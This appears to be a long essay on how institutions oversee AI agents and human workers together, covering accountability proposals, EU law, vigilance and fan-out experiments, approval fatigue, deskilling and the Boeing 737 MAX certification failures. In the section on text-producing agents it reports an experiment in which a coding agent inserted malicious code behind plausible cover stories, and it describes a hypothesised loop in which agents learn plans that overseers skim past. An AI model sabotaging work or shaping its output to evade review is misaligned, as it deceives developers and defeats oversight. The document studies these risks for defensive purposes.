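In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person in charge of an AI agent can be answerable for an action she neither took nor saw. Before the agent starts work, she sets a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which it must refer a matter to a human. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the agenda. Because she had the opportunity to take precautions, she owes an explanation when something goes wrong, even if she was not at fault, which Baum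 and colleagues call strict moral answerability. They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which suggests a different place to look for responsibility. For example, a missing rule is a problem for the person who wrote the agenda, while an agent that ignores a clear rule is more likely a problem for its developer.

In the widow's case, the office's head of survivor claims would have to explain the refusal. She answers for the whole process, so she has to account for the 90-second approvals as well as the misread year. The caseworker is no longer the obvious person to blame. The office still pays the $12,000. Afterwards the head of claims can slow the queue, make the agent refer unclear dates to staff, and reopen the other 399 files.

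The named person can't repair the model herself if the vendor controls it. The Financial Stability Board tells firms to write access, audit and information rights into their contracts with AI suppliers. Without such rights, she takes the blame for failures she has little power to prevent, just as a more junior employee would. Choosing that person is also hard, because many people may take part in approving an AI tool, introducing it and keeping it working. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard makes this point about the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives of financial firms responsible for parts of the business.

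The arrangement is still clearly better than blaming the caseworker, because it gives the forum someone with the power to change the process, but the forum cannot tell from the arrangement whether that person's controls work.

### Proof before use

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, would require agencies to show that their controls work before relying on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some stress that an official may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues from experiments that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. He thinks the policies then do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors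 shift the blame to frontline staff.

He proposes a burden of proof in two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. Then the public or its representatives review that justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they approve.

The office in the example could provide the required evidence with a simple trial. Its managers would plant 100 misread certificates among the ordinary drafts and count how many the caseworkers catch at 90 seconds each. If they catch 30, the reviewers learn that caseworkers would miss 70 percent of such errors, and the office has to slow the queue, narrow the agent's job or give up the plan. The widow would then have a much better chance of a correct decision the first time. If the agent misread her certificate anyway, the agency's leaders would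 have to explain to the reviewers why the trial had underestimated the errors, and could lose permission to use the agent. Green's proposal adds little on compensation, since the widow would still have to appeal and the office would still pay.

Regulators have begun to ask for weaker evidence of this kind. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating staff who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and IMDA added monitoring of override rates and response times to its framework in 2026. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A caseworker who never overrides the agent may be inattentive, or the agent may be very good. The office can distinguish the two cases by planting errors, because it then knows the right answer.

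Requiring proof before use makes applicants wait during the public review, and the office would have to repeat its trial whenever the vendor replaced the model. The old process, in which clerks read every certificate themselves, never had to pass such a review. If clerks misread more certificates than the agent and its hurried checkers do together, rejecting the agent leaves more widows without their money. The review should therefore compare the new process with the old one, which requires measuring how well the clerks did without the agent.

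### The same standards for people and machines

David Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, objects to this difference in scrutiny. *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance* (Hardoon, 2026) gives the example of call centres. Organisations demand full transcripts, real-time monitoring and a kill switch for an AI voice agent, but they check the people who handle the same calls by periodic sampling and a supervisor's judgement. Hardoon thinks safety depends on the whole loop of people and machines, and that institutions should judge every decision-maker in it by the same measurable properties. They would record and score human work as they do AI work, monitor people for fatigue, audit them for bias and limit their authority. Liability rules and insurance would treat the risk of human and machine error alike.

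This would help the widow in one respect. Hardoon complains that organisations dismiss the fatigue of people who receive too many referrals as an operational hiccup, when it is a failure of governance. Under his standards the office would also have to explain the 90-second queue, and it would have recordings of both the agent and the caseworker to draw on. The same party would pay the same amount whether a person or an agent had misread the certificate. The office would then fix whichever part of the process had the worse record, instead of assuming it was the agent.

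To measure its staff as precisely as its AI agents, the office would have to watch them almost all the time. It can pool checks across copies of an agent, but it would have to check each caseworker separately. A fault that affects 1 percent of decisions would probably show up within 299 checks. For a caseworker who makes 20 decisions a day, that means checking every decision for 15 working days.

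Many workers already have something like this. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a report by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, about platform workers, who find jobs through apps such as Uber. In the report, more than 40 percent of these workers described intrusive surveillance, little autonomy and work turned into a game.

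European law prohibits some of what equal measurement might involve. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and the AI Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions. The law is less clear on fatigue. The AI Act's recitals classify it as a physical state outside the ban, so a drowsiness alarm may be lawful even though software that guesses whether a caseworker is upset is not.

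Hardoon concedes that employees and unions will resist these controls and that some people will find them dehumanising. He seems to regard this mainly as a political obstacle, but it is also a reason not to treat people and machines alike. Constant recording takes away a caseworker's privacy and some of her freedom to work in her own way, and nobody has shown that an AI agent loses anything comparable.

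The FSB's June draft guidance suggested that firms with growing numbers of agents should adapt their human-resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final guidance of October 2026 removed that advice and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also told firms to define when an agent must seek human approval.

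Hardoon is right about results. The widow is entitled to a correct decision and an honest explanation whether a person or software handled her claim, so the office should hold both to the same error rate and quality of reasons. That doesn't mean the office should collect the same data about people as about software.

### Legal duties inside the agent

Some lawyers want developers to build agents that obey the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that an agent should refuse to break certain laws even when the person instructing it wants it to. The law could give agents these duties without giving them rights. They think it is especially important to start with government, because an official with perfectly obedient agents could break the law without anyone's cooperation. If a director ordered caseworkers to turn down eligible widows to save money,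 some caseworkers might object or tell a journalist. An agent that follows every order would do neither, so an office that replaced its caseworkers with such agents would lose an unwritten safeguard.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal published in November 2026 in *Law at the Speed of AI*, addresses a "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. AULA would close the gap with an independent registry that ties each agent to one or more identified people or companies. A machine-readable legal document would set out what the agent may do. Software would check the agent's acts against that document as they happen, and the document can incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. Revoking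 the agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch.

These controls would stop some wrongful refusals. Software could block a letter that gave no reasons, or one from an agent with no authority to refuse claims. The widow's letter would probably go out anyway, because the agent applied the right rule to the wrong year. After her appeal, the registry would immediately show who answers for the agent. Revocation could stop every copy of it the same day, but someone would still have to decide to reopen the other 399 files.

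Courts have already made it difficult to avoid paying by blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites two cases from 2024. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. On similar reasoning, the benefits office would owe the widow her money, and the vendor might also be partly liable.

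It is unsettled whether a deployer should be liable even when it took all reasonable care. The AULA paper argues that such strict liability would discourage organisations from using agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the exposure. That could be a reason to adopt a registry, or equally a reason to use fewer agents where mistakes are expensive.

AULA also depends on rules being drafted precisely enough for software to apply. A minimum length of marriage is easy to express in software, but benefit law is full of phrases such as "good cause" that officials and courts interpret case by case. If the software interprets them, the office needs someone to check its interpretations, which brings back the original problem. AULA also can't bind agents whose owners stay outside the registry. The paper lists empirical validation as an open question, so there is not yet evidence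 that the architecture prevents wrongful decisions.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the arrangement of named people, and it spreads their duties along the supply chain. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, disregarding or reversing the system's output, and stopping it.

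Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so an EU office that used the widow's agent would have to comply.

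Neither article sets out a test of whether overseers catch errors. A caseworker with a training certificate, formal authority to reject a draft and 90 seconds to read it might satisfy a lenient reading of both. A stricter court could say that nobody can oversee anything "effectively" at that speed. Baum and colleagues think that Article 14 also allows oversight through limits fixed in advance. If they are right, the head of claims could comply partly by writing good rules for the agent, without having a person approve each letter.

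These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the benefits agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, an EU applicant has to rely mainly on older law, including the General Data Protection Regulation's restrictions on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The caseworker's quick approval might take the refusal outside those restrictions, which is the weakness Green found in policies with this wording.

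The EU Platform Work Directive covers fewer people but protects them better. It applies where software supervises people by assigning jobs, rating drivers or closing their accounts. A human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers.

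The people who oversee the software need the competence and authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That protection directly addresses the crumple-zone problem, since reviewers who risk their jobs by disagreeing with the software will rarely disagree. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support is much vaguer.

Only four EU member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive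 into effect.

In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not even published a draft (*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026). The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistle-blower directive. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the delays were not especially dramatic in countries with recent or coming elections. According to Europinione, she was more worried that the Czech government would use the new law to weaken labour protections in other sectors.

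California banned AI-only firing decisions in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025, objecting that it required notices even from businesses that used innocuous tools. Such a ban covers many employees outside app-based work, but its value depends on what the human has to do. A manager who approves a list of dismissals at the caseworker's pace of one every 90 seconds has made the decisions only formally, and an employee who wants to challenge one will need evidence of how long the manager spent on it and what she looked at.

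## Experiments: the mental load of supervising

A manager can have the time and authority to check every dismissal on her list and still miss the wrongful one, because people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrols could keep a good watch. His paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people watched a dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step a second but occasionally jumped two steps, which they had to report. They missed about 15 percent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

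Claim files are more varied than a dial, so a reviewer's attention may last longer. But a good AI agent makes her job more like Mackworth's test, because errors are rare. If one draft in 10,000 is wrong and she reads 40 a day, she sees a wrong one about once every 250 working days.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the parts of a plant operator's job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. So the more the system can do, the less prepared she is for the rare case when she has to step in. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. A caseworker who decided claims for ten years can probably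 tell when an AI agent's draft looks odd, because she has more to compare it with than a colleague who has only ever approved drafts.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers who want one person to run several robots usually estimate fan-out, the machine counterpart of the span of control, with a short formula:

FO = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, or how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is interaction time, or how long the person needs to bring it back up. If a machine can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives 9/1 + 1 = 10 machines, with the person attending to one while the other nine run.

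If the same supervisor spends a third of her time managing people, she has 40 minutes an hour left for machines. Each machine takes six minutes, so she can supervise six machines.

Even six is optimistic, because it assumes she can be busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With that limit, she has 42 working minutes in the hour. If she spends 20 on her staff, the remaining 22 are enough for only three machines.

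The formula also leaves out waiting. A machine may need help while the operator is busy with another one or has not yet noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the interaction time, which gives FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1. If each machine in the example waits two minutes on average, the number falls from ten to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation to measure how long drones waited for their operator's attention. Twelve people, most with military or pilot training, each directed four drones on bombing missions and answered questions from a simulated commander in a chat window. Counting the delays lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The 36 percent drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected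 within 30 seconds. Operators' failure to notice a drone in trouble accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

The formula can also give too low a number. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people, mostly students, guided simulated robots through a maze to collect objects. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robots still inside. Each person worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

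Crandall and Cummings then asked whether the formula could have predicted this result from sessions with a single team size. Its prediction rose almost in a straight line with the number of robots in those sessions, and was in the right range only when they used sessions with six or eight robots. People with two robots had time to spare and often stepped in before a robot needed help, which shortened the measured neglect time. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions more consistent, but too low.

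So neglect time depends partly on the supervisor's habits. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, splits it into what the robot can do alone and how the person chooses to distribute attention. In three experiments, this model predicted fan-out more accurately than older models, which tended to overestimate it. Perkins also tested commands addressed to a whole group of robots. With these commands, one person could direct more robots but could see and control less of what each one did. An office that gives one instruction to 50 copies of an AI agent makes the same trade-off.

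Published figures for fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at once, vary widely. *Plan or not* (2014) put it at 2.30 in a simulated search-and-rescue task for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't, so each robot took about 43 and 60 percent of the operator's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood, who helped develop the concept, saw performance level off at about eight simulated robots in a search task. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for DARPA, the US military research agency, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. A figure from one of these tasks can't be applied to a benefits office.

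Averages can mislead even within a single task. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a robot arm needed rescuing while it practised four skills, and estimated that ten such robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time. On the easiest skill, the arm needed 21 seconds of help in 41 minutes, so by simple division one person could run well over 100 such arms. But the paper warns that its averages don't limit how many robots may need help at once or how long they wait. An office that needs quick answers has to staff for the busiest minutes, which may come while the supervisor is meeting with an employee.

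### When the machine produces text

Supervisors often have to read an AI agent's output to judge it, which makes the interaction time much longer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that wrote 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, whereas an average adult reads about five. At that speed, a developer could read only a sixth to a ninth of one agent's output as it was written, so anyone who supervises several agents leaves most of the output unread.

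Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft with extensive experience running several coding agents at once. Most typically ran three. They lost track of which agent was doing what, and sometimes missed that one had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

The team then built a dashboard that showed each agent's state and flagged those that needed attention, and tested it on 16 other employees. Each participant had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the dashboard, and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs without it. With the dashboard, they finished an average of 5.69 jobs instead of 4.19, and worked 63 percent faster. The highest number of agents each participant ran at once averaged 3.25 with the dashboard and 2.31 without it.

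Participants' ratings of their own control over the agents and of how well their interventions worked didn't improve significantly. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. More importantly, nobody had to review code. The results show that a better display lets one person keep more agents busy, but not whether that person still catches the agents' mistakes, which an institution also needs to know.

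In an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code into their program, and 94 percent failed to detect it. When a monitoring system displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent still accepted the code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. The researchers attributed 67 percent of the failures to minimal review of the code, 22 percent to the agent's plausible cover stories and 11 percent to trust built up through routine use.

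Automation bias best describes the developers who saw a warning and accepted the code anyway. Those who barely looked at the code had a simpler problem, since they never saw any evidence that could contradict the agent. A manager can give this second group more time or fewer agents, but more time may not help someone who has read the warning and still believes the agent. Deliberate sabotage with a cover story is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so 94 percent is probably too high an estimate for everyday errors.

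In experiments on unfair output, overseers sometimes miss biased results, and they can also introduce bias themselves, as Gaube and colleagues note in their review of the field. A test of oversight therefore has to count the sound decisions overseers spoil as well as the bad ones they catch.

### Asking for approval too often

Developers can make an agent ask permission before it takes a risky step. If it asks often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another just to keep the agent working. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests. This evidence comes largely from interviews and developers' own accounts,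 so it doesn't show how many prompts it takes to impair a person's judgement.

Hospitals have better measurements of a similar problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid, and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Nurses then responded more slowly to real emergencies. Computer security analysts similarly learn to ignore whole classes of alert that have always turned out to be harmless. This is sensible for each analyst, but an attacker can exploit it.

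Unlike an alarm, an approval prompt stops the agent until the person answers. She can't ignore it, so the quickest way to dismiss it is to say yes.

People also tend to check everything when nobody tells them what to look for. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for borderline marks or the kinds of answer that the system tended to mark too generously. The workshops recorded what participants thought of each approach but didn't compare how many wrong marks it caught. An overseer who checks only borderline cases will miss errors that the system makes confidently.

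### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than Bainbridge, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper contains no new experiment. They review other people's findings and argue about where those findings lead.

The studies that Mitchell and colleagues review link prolonged use of AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and less vigilance. Some people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this research concerns people who used AI for their own work. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to oversight because the user of an agent usually also has to supervise it. Applying it this way is reasonable for a developer with a coding agent, but much less so for an outside inspector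 who reads an agent's files and never uses the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that tired people approve quickly, and that developers may treat those approvals as evidence that the agent did well. If developers train the next version on those approvals, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simple, easily skimmed plans, which people check even less. This can happen without the developer intending it. Each step is plausible, and language models already tend to flatter users because users reward it. But Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility, without an experiment that shows it happening. A developer could test for it by checking whether the agent's plans become easier to approve from one version to the next without becoming more accurate.

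A critic might reply that people will adapt, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference might slow adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish clinics began using it to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648.

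Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI in this observational study, so a change in the patients or in how busy the clinics were could explain some of the fall. Still, the drop of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, and it happened among experienced doctors within months. An overseer who only reads finished reports might lose skill faster, because she practises even less than these doctors, who used the AI as an aid.

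Someone who supervises both people and AI might have an advantage here. If she still reads files that caseworkers prepared without an agent, she keeps practising on ordinary evidence and has something to compare the agent's work with. The benefit would disappear once caseworkers started using the agent to draft their files.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Mackworth found that watchers who alternated half an hour on the dial with half an hour off largely avoided the decline, and that telling people whether they had caught or missed each jump also helped. An office can provide similar relief by rotating reviewers between tasks. Feedback is harder to provide, because nobody knows the right answer for most real files. The office would have to plant some errors, as in the trial of the misread marriage certificates, and tell each reviewer how many she found. Mitchell and colleagues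 also recommend planted errors and rotation, as well as regular work without AI to preserve skill.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it online with 199 people who had an AI system's advice on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed bad advice less often than people who were shown the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still sometimes followed it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so firms that choose software by user satisfaction will tend to reject the safer version. Friction also adds to interaction time, which lowers fan-out. If the supervisor in the earlier example spends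 two minutes on each machine instead of one, the formula gives her five machines instead of ten.

Better displays have produced mixed results. The Microsoft dashboard raised output. In the drone experiment, one version of the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became absorbed in perfecting it and overlooked drones that needed attention. In the harder sessions, drones waited in a queue significantly longer than with the version that fired automatically. A dashboard for a mixed office could cause the same problem if it kept suggesting ways to rearrange the agents' work while an employee waited for an answer.

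Conklin and colleagues propose sending fewer alerts to an operator who is busy with another task. Their example is a submarine crew member who watches a cybersecurity display alongside his combat duties. The system would judge how busy he is from the submarine's depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels, without body sensors. When he is busy, it would hold back minor alerts and record them, and he would have to review a sample later. A benefits office could similarly use a supervisor's calendar to judge how busy she is. But the idea is untested, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that it could lead the operator to trust the system too much. It also depends on software that can identify which alerts are minor.

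### The closest case, and the experiment that is missing

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they judged the work of both students and an AI system. The tutors taught weekly statistics classes and graded students' exercises. They also oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students, reading logs of its conversations and giving feedback on at least five a week.

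The tutors found the workload tolerable and had enough freedom in how they worked, but the task was repetitive and they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. The research team then changed the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing conversations gave them a welcome sense of community. But the tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. An institution can remove that doubt only by acting on what overseers report and telling them what it did.

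These tutors had only five conversations a week, so they were far from overloaded. The study also had no comparison group and focused on how tutors experienced the work, so it can't show whether teaching made them better or worse at catching the assistant's errors. And the students were learners, not employees doing the same job as the AI.

None of these experiments put one supervisor in charge of both human workers and AI agents who do the same job. Such an experiment would need three groups of supervisors. Each supervisor in the first group would oversee six people, each in the second six agents, and each in the third three of each. All three groups would receive equally difficult files, the same number of planted errors and the same number of interruptions. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a poor result in the mixed group came from the mixture or from more work.

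The researchers would count the planted errors each supervisor caught and the sound decisions she rejected. They would also measure how long workers and agents waited before she noticed they needed help, and record whether she chose the right kind of correction for each. In some files they could swap the labels, so that a supervisor believed a person had written an agent's draft, and tell her afterwards. Swapping the labels would show whether she checks people's and agents' work differently because of the work itself or because of who she thinks did it.

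Such an experiment would have to be larger than the ones with 12 or 16 participants. Suppose supervisors of a single kind of worker catch 70 percent of planted errors and supervisors of a mixed team catch 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 353 planted errors in each group. At 20 errors per supervisor, that means 18 supervisors per group if every catch is independent. But some supervisors are more careful than others, so results from the same person are correlated. A modest correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement to about 52 supervisors per group, or 156 across three groups. The supervisors should work for several weeks and decide some files without any AI at the beginning and end, because researchers can't detect a loss of skill in a single afternoon in a laboratory.

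## Aviation: licensed pilots and certified aircraft

Nobody has tested whether institutions can oversee humans and AI systems simultaneously, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has supervised both pilots and aircraft since 1958. It licenses pilots and approves aircraft, including the software that now does much of the flying. Different offices handle licensing and approval under different rules.

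An airline pilot in the United States normally needs 1,500 hours of flying to qualify. An FAA-authorised doctor examines airline captains every year until they are 40 and every six months after that. Pilots regularly return to a simulator to show they can still handle emergencies such as an engine failure. The FAA can order a new test if it doubts a pilot's competence, and can suspend or revoke her licence if she breaks the rules.

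An aircraft needs three approvals, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the regulations, a production certificate that the factory can build it repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate that an individual finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. Once aircraft are in service, the FAA can order a repair to every aircraft of the type or ground them all.

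### What connects pilots and aircraft

In addition to her licence, a pilot needs a type rating for each kind of airliner she flies. Each rating requires training and a test on that kind of aircraft. The FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluates what training a new model requires and how much of it pilots of a similar model can skip. The board can do this well only if the manufacturer tells it what has changed.

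Flight recorders store the aircraft's movements and the pilots' inputs on one timeline, so investigators can usually tell whether a person or a computer moved a control.

Pilots can report hazards and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The FAA gives up some deterrence to learn about honest mistakes that it would rarely find by inspection.

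After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes. It has testified to the Senate that it is not a regulator and does not certify people or equipment. It therefore has no part in the approvals it may have to criticise. US law also keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide things from it. The NTSB can recommend changes to the FAA but can't impose them.

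The NTSB can make recommendations about either pilots or aircraft. NTSB's *Colgan Recommendations* (2022) lists measures that followed the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, including a leadership course for new captains and guidance for all pilots on professional conduct. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the NTSB made recommendations about the aircraft's design and what its designers had assumed about pilots.

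### The assumption about pilots

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

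In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk that MCAS might activate by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would feel the control column get heavier or see the trim wheel turn, and would immediately correct the stabiliser with a switch. If it kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, which already had its own procedure, and cut the power to its motor. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

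The rating determined how robust the system had to be. FAA rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but the lower rating made it easier to justify letting MCAS rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. In a fact sheet, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) maintains that relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement anyway.

Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The most thorough examination of such assumptions is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an independent chair and 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. They could not tell what evidence the FAA had for its guidance on reaction times. A three-second figure went back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots, unlike airline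 pilots on a routine flight, know which failure is coming. The specialists also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to react than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the problem.

A few seconds matter because the stabiliser keeps moving. To show that pilots could recover, Boeing assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees in total. MCAS could move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds and 2.7 degrees in ten. On the Lion Air flight, the first nose-down command lasted ten seconds.

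Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser and did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots.

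Boeing had some evidence that four seconds was too short. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and was not required to. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. However, the test pilot finding comes from an internal Boeing document, so it doesn't depend on the staff's interpretation.

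### What pilots and their trainers did not know

In early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' operating manual, around the time it extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process that required certification, operations and human-factors staff to agree to the removal. The Flight Standardization Board therefore assessed training needs without fully understanding the software.

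Boeing wanted to keep the differences small so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes an internal email from 2013 about a plan to avoid extra certification work and training by describing MCAS as part of an existing function. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

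The FAA asked whether the many small changes together called for more training. Boeing replied that no earlier model had been assessed this way and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer in January 2016.

Information also failed to pass from one crew to the next. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same problem in the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings to maintenance staff but did not mention cutting the power.

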